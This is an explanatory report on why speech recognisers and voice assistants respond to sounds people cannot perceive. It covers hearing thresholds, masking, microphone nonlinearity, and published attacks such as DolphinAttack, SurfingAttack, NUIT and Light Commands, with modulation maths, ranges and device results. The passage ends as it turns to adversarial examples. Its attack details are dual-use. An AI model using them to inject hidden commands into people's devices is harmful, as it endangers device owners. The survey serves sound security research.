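# Why speech recognition systems respond to sounds people cannot perceive, and what this means for security

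## How people hear and how a speech recogniser receives sound

A speech recogniser turns recorded sound into text, today usually with a neural network. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa use one to transcribe requests, which they then carry out. Nearly everything they act on is ordinary speech, but they also respond to some sounds that a person beside the device does not hear, notice or recognise as speech.

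The best-known demonstration is *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017). The team shifted spoken commands above 20 kHz, the usual upper limit of human hearing, and played them to phones, computers, a smart speaker and a car. An iPhone started a FaceTime call, Google Now put a phone into airplane mode, and an Audi's navigation system accepted an instruction. The team tested 16 products that used seven speech recognisers, and counted a trial as a success only when the recogniser transcribed the inaudible command exactly.

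### The range of hearing

Sound is a rapid fluctuation of air pressure. Its frequency, in hertz (cycles per second) or kilohertz (thousands of cycles per second), corresponds roughly to pitch. Textbooks give the range of human hearing as 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and speech occupies the lower part of this range. According to *Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues, 2025), the average spectrum of speech falls quickly above 4 to 5 kHz, and telephone networks have long carried speech in a bandwidth of 4 kHz.

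The strength of a sound is its sound pressure level, in decibels (dB):

$$L = 20 \log_{10}(p/p_0)$$

Here *p* is the pressure of the sound and *p*₀ is a fixed reference of 20 micropascals, close to the faintest tone a healthy young ear can detect. Multiplying the pressure by ten adds 20 dB, and doubling it adds about 6 dB. Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, put the range from the faintest audible sound to a painful one at about 150 dB. Engineers also use decibels for ratios. A signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB means the wanted sound has a hundred times the power of everything else in the recording.

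The absolute threshold of hearing is the lowest level at which a listener can detect a pure tone in silence. The ear is most sensitive near 4 kHz, and the threshold is much higher towards either end of the frequency range. It climbs steeply at high frequencies, but hearing does not stop abruptly at 20 kHz. In *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues (2022) measured the threshold in listeners selected because they could hear tones above 20 kHz. The median rose from 39.3 dB at 14.6 kHz to 115.5 dB at 26.4 kHz, a more than 6,000-fold increase in sound pressure. They therefore define ultrasound as starting at 17.8 kHz and regard the belief that people can never hear it as a popular error. The rest of this report uses the more common definition, sound above about 20 kHz. Such sound is inaudible at the levels people normally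 encounter, but some people can hear it if it is loud enough.

Age moves the limit down. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, tested both ears of 162 healthy adults in China. The percentage of ears that responded to a tone fell like this:

| Frequency | Age 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 | 61–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
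| 12.5 kHz | 100 | 100 | 93.2 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| 14 kHz | 100 | 96.0 | 79.5 | 59.0 | 45.2 |
| 16 kHz | 100 | 64.0 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 16.1 |
| 18 kHz | 78.3 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 20 kHz | 52.2 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

Hearing in the general population is probably worse than these figures suggest, because Wang and colleagues excluded smokers, drinkers and anyone with a history of noise exposure. Even people who responded did not always hear the sound easily. At 16 kHz, those in their forties and fifties who responded needed a median of 55 dB above the reference level for normal hearing, compared with 25 dB for those in their twenties. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in older adults*, with 334 participants aged 60 and over, found responses in more than 93% of ears at frequencies up to 11.25 kHz, but fewer at 12.5 and 14 kHz.

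The pattern is much the same for a complex sound as for pure tones. *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, a study of dental drill noise, included a stimulus with no sound below 15 kHz. It was heard by 20 of 25 teenagers and 16 of 23 young adults, but by none of the 14 older adults.

Near-ultrasound is sound from about 16 to 20 kHz, or slightly above. Many adults cannot hear it, but ordinary loudspeakers can play it. Zhang and colleagues kept their commands out of the 18 to 20 kHz band because children can still hear sounds there.

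### Masking

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, even one well inside the range of hearing, because of how the inner ear separates frequencies. Sound travels as a wave along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue inside the cochlea, which is a coiled tube full of fluid. Each frequency moves the membrane most at a particular place, and the nerve endings there respond. The ear therefore works like a row of overlapping filters, each passing a narrow range of frequencies.

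The width of such a range is the critical band. Painter and Spanias give it as about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz and about 20% of the centre frequency above that, or about 800 Hz at 4 kHz. Researchers can measure it by putting a faint, narrow noise between two louder tones and slowly moving the tones apart. The noise stays equally hard to hear while all three sounds share a critical band, then becomes much easier to hear once the tones leave the band.

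Masking occurs when a louder sound makes a quieter one near it in frequency or time inaudible. How much is hidden depends on the kind of sound. In one measurement that Painter and Spanias report, a band of noise around 410 Hz at 80 dB was just loud enough to hide a 410 Hz tone at 76 dB. A 1 kHz tone at 80 dB hid much less, masking a band of noise around it only up to 56 dB. Hissing or dense sounds therefore hide more than clear tones do.

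Masking spreads unevenly to neighbouring critical bands. In the usual model, it falls by about 25 dB for each band below the louder sound but by only about 10 dB for each band above it, so a low rumble masks higher sounds better than a whistle masks lower ones. According to Painter and Spanias, masking begins 1 or 2 milliseconds before the louder sound starts and continues for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops. Masking before the louder sound, called backward masking, seems paradoxical, and researchers understand it less well than forward masking, which follows the sound. *PsyAcoustX*, a paper describing a software package for hearing research, attributes forward masking to recovery processes in the cochlea and, more tentatively, backward masking to attention or to confusion between the two sounds.

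Software can combine all this into a masking threshold, which is the level below which an added sound cannot be heard at each frequency and moment of a recording. The software adds up the masking from every tone and noise in the recording, then uses either that total or the absolute threshold, whichever is higher. The result is an estimate for an average listener. The playback volume is also unknown, and Painter and Spanias point out that designers of audio formats have to assume one.

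MP3 compression depends on estimating the masking threshold. An encoder cuts music into short frames, splits each frame into frequency bands and estimates the threshold. It then stores each band with just enough precision to keep the rounding error below that threshold. Stereo sound on a compact disc takes about 1,411 kilobits per second. According to Herre and colleagues, MP3 gives good or transparent quality at 128 to 192 kilobits per second, seven to eleven times less. The decoded music is numerically a poor copy of the original. The encoder's designers deliberately accepted a worse signal-to-noise ratio because the ear does not respond to that ratio. The numbers that make up a recording can therefore change a great deal without the listener hearing a difference.

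### From air pressure to numbers

A phone or smart speaker first picks up sound with a microphone. The most common type in these devices has a thin flexible membrane beside a rigid perforated plate, and the two together hold an electric charge. Sound bends the membrane, which changes its distance from the plate and so changes the electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above those the device is meant to record. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the remaining signal at regular intervals, and each measurement is called a sample.

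A recording can contain only frequencies below half its sampling rate, because capturing an oscillation requires more than two samples per cycle. Speech recognisers usually work with audio sampled at 16 kHz (16,000 samples per second), which contains no frequencies above 8 kHz.

The converter turns frequencies over the limit into lower ones. For example, a 9 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz gives the same numbers as a 7 kHz tone. Engineers put the low-pass filter ahead of the converter to prevent this.

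Phones generally record at a higher rate, typically 44.1 kHz, and software reduces it afterwards. Quite different current systems use 16 kHz. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) reports this rate for the speech component of Google's Gemma 4 models, and *Au-M-ol* (2026) reports it for a medical system built on the widely used recogniser Whisper. Some related technology uses a higher rate. *EntangleCodec* (2026) describes a tokeniser, a component that turns sound into a sequence of discrete codes, which works at 24 kHz and so captures frequencies only up to 12 kHz, still far below ultrasound.

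Most recognisers do not pass the raw samples to the network. They compute a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. In Au-M-ol the computation runs as follows. The software takes a window of 25 milliseconds, which is 400 samples, and finds the energy at each frequency in it with a Fourier transform. It sorts these energies into 80 bands on the mel scale, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, much as critical bands are. It takes the logarithm of each band's total, moves 10 milliseconds along and repeats. In the notation of *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026), the value for band *i* at moment *m* is

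$$S(i,m) = \log\Big(\sum_k |\mathrm{STFT}\{x[n]\}|^2\, M_i[k] + \epsilon\Big)$$

where STFT (short-time Fourier transform) stands for the windowed Fourier transform of the samples *x*[*n*], *M*ᵢ[*k*] is the weight that band *i* gives to frequency *k*, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm defined in silence. Thirty seconds of sound, 480,000 samples, become a grid of 80 by 3,000.

The spacing of the bands in this grid is modelled on human hearing, but the formula does not account for masking. It does not lower the value of a quiet band when the band next to it is loud, or when a loud sound ended 50 milliseconds earlier. The logarithm also shrinks the difference between loud and faint sounds, so a band with a hundredth of the power of another has a value only 4.6 lower. Sound that people cannot perceive can therefore reach the network as ordinary input.

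### From numbers to action

Recognisers differ in how their networks process the grid. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) examines Kaldi, a toolkit in which the network estimates how probable each speech sound is for each short stretch of sound. A separate search then uses a dictionary and a grammar to find the most likely sequence of words. Other recognisers use a single network to convert sound into written characters.

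Newer systems called audio-language models feed sound directly into a language model, which replies in text or speech. These models also start from a spectrogram. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how LFM2-Audio condenses the spectrogram into 12.5 units per second, which the language model processes in the same way as pieces of text. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) removes the separate audio network, so the language model has to learn to interpret the spectrogram itself.

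The word error rate, the standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes, is the number of words substituted, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "open the front door" and the system writes "open the back door", one of the four words is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. Every word counts equally, so a low average rate is weak evidence that the system got the most important word right.

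A voice assistant adds one step before the recogniser and one after it. First, it keeps the microphone on and waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", before it accepts requests. After recognition, other software matches the text to an action the device can perform, such as placing a call, sending a message or opening a web page, and carries it out.

In 2017, Alexa accepted its wake word from anyone, while Siri was meant to respond only to its owner's voice. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of them woke the phone. After the wake word, the assistants did not check who was speaking.

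### What "not perceived" can mean

Only some hidden commands are inaudible, although that is the usual word for them. A person can fail to perceive a command in five ways, each with its own cause.

A sound may be outside a person's hearing range. Ultrasound at ordinary levels is outside the range of practically everyone, while near-ultrasound may be inaudible to a fifty-year-old but plainly audible to a child in the same room. Paying attention does not help a person hear a sound outside their range, because their ear does not detect it.

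A masked sound is within the range of human hearing, and the listener would hear it if it were playing alone. Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing thresholds of MP3 to shape adversarial examples, which are recordings with small alterations designed to make a network produce a chosen wrong text. The thresholds helped them keep the alterations close to the limit of audibility.

Some commands are fully audible, but people do not recognise them as speech. Schönherr and colleagues cite garbled commands from 2016 that listeners mostly took for noise, but add that a thoughtful listener might still become suspicious.

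Speech can also be loud enough for a person to notice but too faint to understand. At that level, the listener hears a murmur at most, while a microphone closer to the source may record usable speech.

Finally, a person may hear the sound clearly but not find it suspicious. Amazon's devices have reacted to a normally spoken purchase command in a television commercial. A song that carries a command is another example if the listener takes it for an ordinary song.

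These differences affect how to read the evidence, because each kind of claim needs its own test. An audiometer can establish that a tone is out of range. Testing whether a sound is masked requires listeners to compare the altered recording with the original. People who cannot write down the hidden words may still hear that something is wrong with the recording. Even those who would hear it if asked may not notice it while having dinner. Zhang and colleagues base their claim of inaudibility on frequency. This is a good approximation for commands above 20 kHz, although people can hear sounds at those frequencies if they are loud enough.

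### The puzzle of the ultrasonic command

The 2017 experiment is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with how devices record sound. The microphone, the low-pass filter and the converter are all meant to keep out sounds above 20 kHz. Any that got through would still have to remain after the reduction to a 16 kHz sampling rate, and the spectrogram has no band for ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues list these doubts themselves and note that earlier researchers had thought it impossible for such devices to receive a voice above 20 kHz.

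A network that receives nothing above 8 kHz cannot detect ultrasound. Yet the transcripts matched the commands word for word, so speech below 8 kHz must have reached the recognisers, although no one had played any. This speech signal formed inside the devices, before the filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to nonlinearity, which makes a microphone or amplifier output frequencies that were absent from its input.

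## Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech

An ideal microphone is linear, meaning that its output voltage is proportional to the sound pressure. The output then contains the same frequencies as the sound. A 25 kHz tone would produce a 25 kHz signal, which the low-pass filter would remove. Real microphones and amplifiers are close to linear for ordinary sounds but less so for loud ones. When the output is not proportional to the input, it contains frequencies that were not in the original sound.

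Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, illustrate this with two inaudible tones, at 25 kHz and 30 kHz. When a nonlinear microphone receives them together, its output also contains their difference, 5 kHz, which people can hear and recognisers can process. The output contains tones at 50, 55 and 60 kHz as well, but the filter passes only frequencies below about 20 kHz, so it removes those and keeps the 5 kHz tone. Speech is a mixture of many tones, so an attacker needs ultrasound whose difference tones combine to form a spoken command.

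### The squared term

Zhang and colleagues model the microphone and amplifier with two terms:

$$s_{out} = A\,s + B\,s^2$$

Here *s* is the incoming sound, *A* is the ordinary gain and *B* is the gain of an extra term proportional to the square of the sound. Song and Mittal's version also has cubes and higher powers, but these are usually weaker, and the square is enough to explain the effect. The squared term is negligible for a quiet sound, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller, but it can be large enough to matter for a loud one.

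The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the waveform of the command. AM radio stations use the same method, amplitude modulation. If *m* is the speech waveform, scaled to stay between −1 and 1, and *f*₍c₎ is the carrier frequency, the sound in the air is

$$s = (1+m)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

All of its energy lies close to the carrier frequency. A person nearby hears nothing, and the filter removes the term *As*. The squared term is different:

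$$B s^2 = B(1+m)^2\cos^2(2\pi f_c t) = \frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2\,[1+\cos(4\pi f_c t)]$$

The cosine on the right oscillates at twice the carrier frequency, so the filter removes whatever it multiplies. What remains is the low-frequency part:

$$B\left(\frac{1}{2} + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right)$$

The constant ½ is a steady voltage and carries no sound. The *m* is the spoken command, which is now in the speech band even though no sound was played there. Recovering a low-frequency signal from a high-frequency one is called demodulation. Radio receivers have a circuit for this, but in the microphone it is an unintended effect. The last term, *m*²/2, distorts the command.

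To see how large the residue is, suppose *m* is a 1 kHz tone of strength 0.5, so that *m* = 0.5 cos(2π·1000*t*). The middle part gives 0.5*B* at 1 kHz. Half the square of *m* is 0.125 cos²(2π·1000*t*), which equals 0.0625 + 0.0625 cos(2π·2000*t*). Multiplying by *B* gives an unwanted tone of 0.0625*B* at 2 kHz. Its amplitude is an eighth of the wanted tone's, or 18 dB lower.

For a tone of any strength *a*, the wanted part is *aB* and the residue is *a*²*B*/4, so the residue is *a*/4 times the wanted part. Weaker modulation therefore makes the command cleaner but fainter. Real speech leaves a more complex residue because it contains many tones, and squaring them together produces the sum and difference frequencies of every pair. *SurfingAttack* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the same squared residue and states that the command must dominate what the microphone records for the attack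 to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on standalone microphones before attacking any product. They modulated a 2 kHz tone onto a 20 kHz carrier and played it to two types of microphone, one of them the miniature type used in phones. Both output a 2 kHz signal. They then tried the word "Hey" and compared the recordings with the original using mel-cepstral distortion, which measures how much two sounds differ in the features that recognisers use. An ordinary audible playback scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic version 7.6, just under the score of 8 below which recognisers typically accept speech.

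The filter and the lower sampling rate do not protect against an ultrasonic command, because the squared term has already put a somewhat distorted copy of the command in the speech band, which both preserve.

### The same recogniser on different devices

Across the 16 products in the *DolphinAttack* experiments, the greatest distance at which an attack worked ranged from 2 cm to 175 cm. Most of the tested models ran Siri, and their results show how little the name of the assistant predicts:

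| Device running Siri | Greatest distance for a request (cm) | Greatest distance for the wake word (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 | 110 |
| Apple Watch | 111 | 164 |
| iPad mini 4 | 91.6 | 50.5 |
| MacBook | 31 | not applicable |
| iPhone SE | 30 | 25 |
| iPhone SE, another unit | 21 | 24 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 | 12 |
| iPhone 5s | 7.5 | 10 |
| iPhone 6s | 4 | 12 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 |

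An iPhone 4s accepted an ultrasonic request from more than forty times as far away as an iPhone 6s did. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the microphones, amplifiers and filters, which differ between models and so send different audio to the same recogniser. Assistants of the time typically sent requests to a server for transcription, so the phones' own software is less likely to have caused the differences. However, the devices ran several versions of Apple's operating system, which makes the comparison imperfect. Two iPhone SE units with the same hardware gave similar results.

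In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu tested the iPhone 6 Plus more directly in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*. They played an 18 kHz tone at increasing levels to that phone and to an iPhone X and measured what each recorded. The iPhone X stopped responding linearly at 73 dB, while the iPhone 6 Plus did so only at 115 dB, a sound pressure more than a hundred times higher. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the iPhone 6 Plus's low-gain amplifier, whose output stays well below the maximum voltage, where the response starts to become nonlinear.

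The low gain also made the phone worse at recognising ordinary speech. When Xia and colleagues played a spoken command at the volume of a soft voice from 50 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke in 10% of trials and recognised none of the requests, while the iPhone X and XR woke and recognised the request every time. The researchers suspect this is why Apple moved to higher gain in later models.

Researchers disagree about which component produces the demodulated tone. Xia and colleagues treat the amplifier as the nonlinear part, but Zhang and colleagues found the tone at the output of the microphone itself, before the preamplifier. The explanation works either way, because both components come before the filter.

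Hardware determines how strong and clean the recovered speech is, and the recogniser then determines whether it is good enough. Using the same microphone on one iPhone SE, Siri accepted a request from up to 30 cm away, while voice search in Google's Chrome browser worked only up to 16 cm. Both worked over similar ranges of carrier frequency, as expected if the hardware set those ranges. On a Nexus 7 tablet, commands became unacceptable at carrier frequencies where the distortion was stronger than the wanted tone.

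The content of the command matters too. A ten-digit telephone number is harder to get recognized than "turn on airplane mode", because every digit must be right, while "airplane" alone may be enough for the assistant to act. Language made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues tried three commands in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish on an Apple Watch, the average success rate for each command was at least 96%.

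Recognisers also tolerate distortion that a listener would probably notice if the recording were played back. Yan and colleagues analysed one recovered command and found weak frequencies from 5 to 8 kHz and new energy between 10 and 20 kHz. The attack still worked on many devices. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the features recognisers compute, which give most weight to low frequencies.

### Range, noise and leakage

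Background noise interferes with the recovered speech as it does with ordinary speech. Zhang and colleagues played recorded noise to imitate an office, a café and a street while they attacked an Apple Watch. The wake phrase "Hey Siri" worked every time in the office and the café and in 90% of trials in the street. The success rate for "Turn on airplane mode" fell from 100% in the office (55 to 65 dB) to 80% in the café and 30% in the street (75 to 85 dB). Noise affects longer commands more because each added word is another chance for an error.

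Distance weakens an ultrasonic command faster than it weakens a voice. In open space, sound pressure halves when the distance doubles, a loss of 6 dB. The speech that the microphone recovers from ultrasound depends on the square of the pressure, so it falls to a quarter, a loss of 12 dB. An attacker who halves the distance doubles the pressure and makes the recovered command four times as strong.

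When Song and Mittal raised their speaker's power about 2.6 times, the range of their attack on an Android phone grew 1.6 times, from 222 to 354 cm. Range therefore grew roughly with the square root of power, so doubling it would take about four times the power. At one setting, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on the phone at 3 m and in 40 of 50 on an Amazon Echo at 2 m. Song and Mittal attributed the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone.

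More power can also make the attack audible. Amplitude modulation spreads the signal above and below the carrier frequency by up to the highest frequency in the speech. If the command contains frequencies up to 6 kHz, the carrier has to be above 26 kHz to keep the whole signal above 20 kHz. When Zhang and colleagues used lower carriers with a phone as the source, part of the signal fell into the audible range and sounded like crickets.

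Even with a high carrier, an attack can still produce audible speech in the room, because the attacker's amplifier and loudspeaker are also slightly nonlinear. A squared term in their response creates this speech before the ultrasound reaches its target. The leakage grows as the speaker gets louder, but an attacker can reduce it by dividing the signal among several speakers. LipRead, an attack that used an array of speakers, reached 25 feet (7.6 m), according to Yan and colleagues.

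The ultrasound may also be loud enough to hear. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 dB at 10 cm from their speaker. Half of Weichenberger and colleagues' specially selected listeners could hear a 26.4 kHz tone at 115.5 dB. If the level falls by 6 dB with each doubling of distance, such a listener might hear a 26.4 kHz tone as strong as Zhang and colleagues' ultrasound within about 30 cm of the speaker. Practically no one would hear it from farther away, where most bystanders would be.

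Ultrasound in air is also directional, and obstacles weaken it badly, so the attacks described so far required a clear path from a special speaker to the device. Later researchers tried to remove the need for the clear path or the special speaker.

### Through the table

Yan and colleagues sent the ultrasound through a tabletop instead of through the air. A small vibrating disc attached under the table produces waves that travel along the tabletop and through the body of a phone lying on it to the microphone. The squared term then produces the speech, as it does with ultrasound sent through the air.

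To confirm that the sound traveled through the table, the researchers blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. An ultrasonic command sent through the air, which had woken the phone before, no longer worked, but one sent through the table still did.

Yan and colleagues successfully attacked 15 of 17 phone models. The demodulated test signal was much stronger on the 15 vulnerable phones (−35 to −37.4 dB) than on the two resistant ones, a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+ (−61.4 dB) and a Huawei Mate 9 (−75.6 dB). They then installed the same operating system on the Note 10+ and on a vulnerable Xiaomi Mi 8. The attack still worked on the Xiaomi and still failed on the Samsung, which rules out the phone makers' own versions of Android as the reason. Because the software was the same, this test is stronger evidence for the role of hardware than the comparison of Siri devices. Both resistant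 phones had curved backs, and Yan and colleagues consider the structure and materials of the body the most likely cause.

The table matters as much as the phone. When a wave meets the boundary between two materials, part of it reflects. How much gets through depends on each material's acoustic impedance, a property set by its density and the speed of sound in it:

$$T = \frac{4 Z_t Z_d}{(Z_t + Z_d)^2}$$

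*T* is the fraction of the wave's intensity that crosses, and *Z*₍t₎ and *Z*₍d₎ are the impedances of the table and the device. If the impedances are equal, *T* is 1. If one is ten times the other, *T* is 0.33. For a glass-bodied phone, Yan and colleagues calculate a *T* of 0.97 to 0.99 on an aluminium table and 0.31 to 0.46 on medium-density fibreboard, a common material for cheap desks.

The measured ranges differed far more than these fractions did. A command succeeded in every trial at the far end of a 30-foot (9.1 m) aluminium strip, the longest Yan and colleagues could buy. The limit on fibreboard was 50 cm or less, which they attribute to that table's greater thickness as well as the mismatch in impedance. The attack failed on a plastic table. Books and other objects on the table had no effect, and phone cases had little, but one tablecloth with a soft backing stopped the attack.

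The wave travels through the table, so noise in the room interferes less. With noise at 75 to 85 dB, the request "read my message" succeeded in 80% of trials. Zhang and colleagues reported 30% at a similar noise level, but with a different device and command, so the table may explain only part of the difference.

The assistant's spoken reply can reveal a silent command, so Yan and colleagues first told the phone to lower its volume, then picked up its replies with a microphone under the table. Five volunteers acting as victims, who were not looking at their screens, neither heard nor felt anything. This small test supports only the claim that people do not notice the attack under those conditions. The attack did not reach the microphones of the Amazon Echo or Google Home, which Yan and colleagues attributed to energy lost at the boundary and to the position of the microphones.

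### From an ordinary speaker

The NUIT attack replaces the special equipment of earlier attacks with a phone, laptop, television or car radio, which plays near-ultrasound hidden in an app, web page or video. The attacker therefore does not have to be nearby. The target can be another device in the room or the one playing the sound.

Ordinary loudspeakers reach only about 22 kHz, and Xia and colleagues treat sound above 16 kHz as inaudible, which leaves a band 6 kHz wide. The usual amplitude modulation produces two mirror-image copies of the speech, one on each side of the carrier, so speech that contains frequencies up to 6 kHz takes up 12 kHz, too much for this band. Xia and colleagues therefore used single-sideband modulation, which transmits the carrier and just one copy.

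The microphone's squared term still recovers the command, but with a different residue. The low-frequency part becomes

$$B\left(\frac{1}{2} + m + \frac{m^2 + \hat{m}^2}{2}\right)$$

where *m̂* is the speech waveform with every component shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For the 1 kHz tone of strength 0.5, *m*² + *m̂*² is 0.25 (cos² + sin²), which is always 0.25. The residue is then constant and the unwanted 2 kHz tone disappears. Speech still leaves some distortion, since every pair of tones in it leaves a difference frequency.

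In NUIT, part of the modulated signal passes the low-pass filter, but it lies above 16 kHz, outside the range that recognisers use, and does not stop them from transcribing the command. Zhang and colleagues had argued that this part of the signal would spoil the recording and make carriers just below 20 kHz ineffective.

Sixteen of 17 devices accepted commands from a separate speaker, the exception again being the iPhone 6 Plus. Ten could also be attacked through their own speakers, but only the iPhone X, XR and 8 could be attacked this way without an audible reply, because Siri on those phones controls the volume of its replies separately from the volume of other sound. These attacks also have very little time, because once an assistant detects the wake word, it mutes the device's speaker or turns it down to pick up the request. The shortest delay Xia and colleagues measured before this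 happened was 0.77 seconds, so the whole request has to fit into that time. "Open the door" fits if spoken quickly, but a Spanish request to send a text message was too long.

The range depended on the speaker. These are the greatest distances at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded:

| Device playing the sound | To an iPhone XR (cm) | To an Echo Dot (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 | 6 |
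| MacBook Pro | 9 | 30 |
| Ford Fusion car audio | 30 | 210 |
| Samsung television | 35 | 350 |

Xia and colleagues attribute Siri's shorter ranges to its check of the owner's voice, which tolerates less distortion in the wake word. Noise also limited the attack. At 25 cm, requests to an Android phone succeeded every time in a quiet room but in only 40% of trials at 70 dB, the level of a café. One phone could not play the signal because its speaker was too weak above 16 kHz.

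File compression stopped some attacks. MP3 and WMA files at 128 kilobits per second discard much of the sound above 16 kHz, and commands to Siri stored in these formats always failed. Compression did not protect the tested Google, Alexa and Cortana devices, whose wake words need a narrower range of frequencies and were still recognizable. A website that compresses uploaded videos may therefore block some commands by accident.

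The weakest part of the claim is that people cannot hear the sound. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most adults up to the age of 40 could hear a 16 kHz tone if it was loud enough. Xia and colleagues aimed to keep their signal below the threshold of hearing, which rises steeply around this frequency, but they accept that some young people may hear it.

The newest devices in these tests date from about 2021, so the success rates may not apply to phones sold since, which may have different microphones or software that rejects such commands. However, a microphone that is nonlinear at the level of the incoming ultrasound will still demodulate it.

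### Beacons and lasers

Devices can also pick up some sounds people cannot hear without relying on nonlinearity, as they do with tracking beacons. A tracking beacon is a short, coded near-ultrasonic signal that a television advert, a web page or a shop loudspeaker can play. An app on a nearby phone detects the code through the microphone and can report which advert was on or which shop the user entered. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent warning letters to developers whose apps contained such tracking code. Arp and colleagues treated the technique as a threat to privacy in *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2017).

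A phone that records at 44.1 kHz captures a 19 kHz beacon directly, so the microphone doesn't need to demodulate it. The signal comes through the linear term *As*, and the app looks for it at the frequency the loudspeaker played.

Near-ultrasound can carry harmless data in the same way. Xia and colleagues list systems that connect television programmes to phone apps over 2.7 m, or send data over 25 m, without using the microphone's nonlinearity. A system that did use it worked over 10 cm. The systems differ in other ways too, but the microphone's linear response has a clear advantage in range because it weakens in proportion to the sound pressure, while the nonlinear response weakens in proportion to the square of the pressure.

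Beacons have little effect on speech recognisers, which usually discard everything above 8 kHz, including the beacon's code. Only software written to look for the beacon reacts to it. Discarding high frequencies in software would also stop an app from reading beacons, but it would not stop an ultrasonic voice command, because the microphone has already turned the command into low-frequency speech. The risk from beacons therefore depends on which apps are allowed to use the microphone and what they do with the recording. Beacons are evidence that phones record sound their owners cannot hear, but not that a recogniser can mistake it for speech.

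Unlike ultrasound, a laser can deliver speech to the recogniser without any sound in the room. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the opening of a microphone and varied its brightness with the waveform of a command. The microphone produced the same electrical signal as it would have for the spoken command. According to a poster from the project, also called *Light Commands*, more than 17 voice-controlled systems responded.

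Light travels much farther than ultrasound without spreading out. According to a news report, *Researchers Use Laser Light Commands to Hack Smart Devices*, most of the smart speakers and assistants responded to laser commands at 164 feet (50 m), the greatest distance in the main tests. iPhones responded only at 33 feet (10 m) and Android phones at 16 feet (5 m). In a long hallway, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo still responded at 361 feet (110 m). In another test, a laser reached a Google Home through a window from a nearby building 250 feet (76 m) away.

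The attack needs an unobstructed line to the microphone and precise aim and focus. In *Light Commands*, a conference talk on the same work, Rampazzi names both as limits, along with background noise and the difficulty of knowing how the device has responded.

The first paper left open why a microphone responds to light. The two main explanations were the photoelectric effect, in which light creates a current directly in the microphone's chip, and photoacoustic effects, in which light causes vibration, for example by heating the membrane or the air around it. In *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones*, Cyr, Sugawara and Fu tested these explanations on four microphones by changing one condition at a time.

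They first tested how the microphones' output varied with the frequency of the signal. Light that acts on the chip should produce about the same output at every frequency, while a vibrating membrane should respond more strongly to low frequencies and have a resonance, a frequency at which it vibrates most easily. In three of the microphones, aiming the laser at the chip gave a nearly flat response. Aiming it at the membrane gave a stronger response at low frequencies and a peak between 10 and 20 kHz, close to the membrane's resonance. Intact microphones responded the same way as when the laser struck the exposed membrane.

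Changing the colour of the light gave less consistent results. Photoacoustic effects should be stronger with blue light, which the membrane absorbs better, while photoelectric effects should be stronger with red. Two microphones responded more strongly as the light became bluer, the response of a third hardly changed, and the fourth showed no clear pattern.

Finally, Cyr and colleagues put the microphones in a chamber and pumped out air. A current created in the chip should not depend on air pressure, but the output of all four microphones changed. It fell in three, which suggests that heated air supplied much of the signal. It rose in the fourth, probably because the thinner air damped the membrane less. Cyr and colleagues conclude that photoacoustic effects dominate, though they did not determine which of several possible effects contributes most.

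In a laser command, the brightness of the beam follows the speech waveform and the heating follows the brightness, so the vibration has the frequencies of speech from the start. The command therefore involves neither ultrasound nor the squared term. None of the five ways of failing to perceive a sound applies, because there is no sound for a person in the room to hear. They might see the beam, though, since Cyr and colleagues used visible red, green and blue light.

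Microphone design again made a large difference. In one of the four microphones, the opening did not lead straight to the centre of a membrane, and the signal was about a tenth as strong as the others'. All four had a light-blocking coating over the chip, but it did not prevent the effect.

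## Commands masked by louder speech or music

Ultrasonic and laser commands work because the microphone turns a signal people cannot hear into speech. A hidden command can also be sound within the speech band. Both the microphone and the listener's ear receive this sound, but louder speech or music masks it for the listener. The spectrogram keeps the masked sound, so the difference between the system and the listener lies in the network rather than the microphone.

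Mixing a faint recording of someone saying "open the door" into a loud song would usually leave the transcript unchanged. The attacker needs a faint sound that has an outsized effect on the network, and such sounds do not resemble speech. Schönherr and colleagues played some of these sounds to 22 listeners without the recordings that had masked them, and none of the listeners recognised any speech.

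### Steering the transcript

An adversarial example for speech is the sum of an ordinary recording *x* and a perturbation *δ*, a small change to each of its samples. The recogniser *f* transcribes *x* more or less correctly but transcribes the sum as a text *y* that the attacker has chosen:

$$f(x+\delta) = y$$

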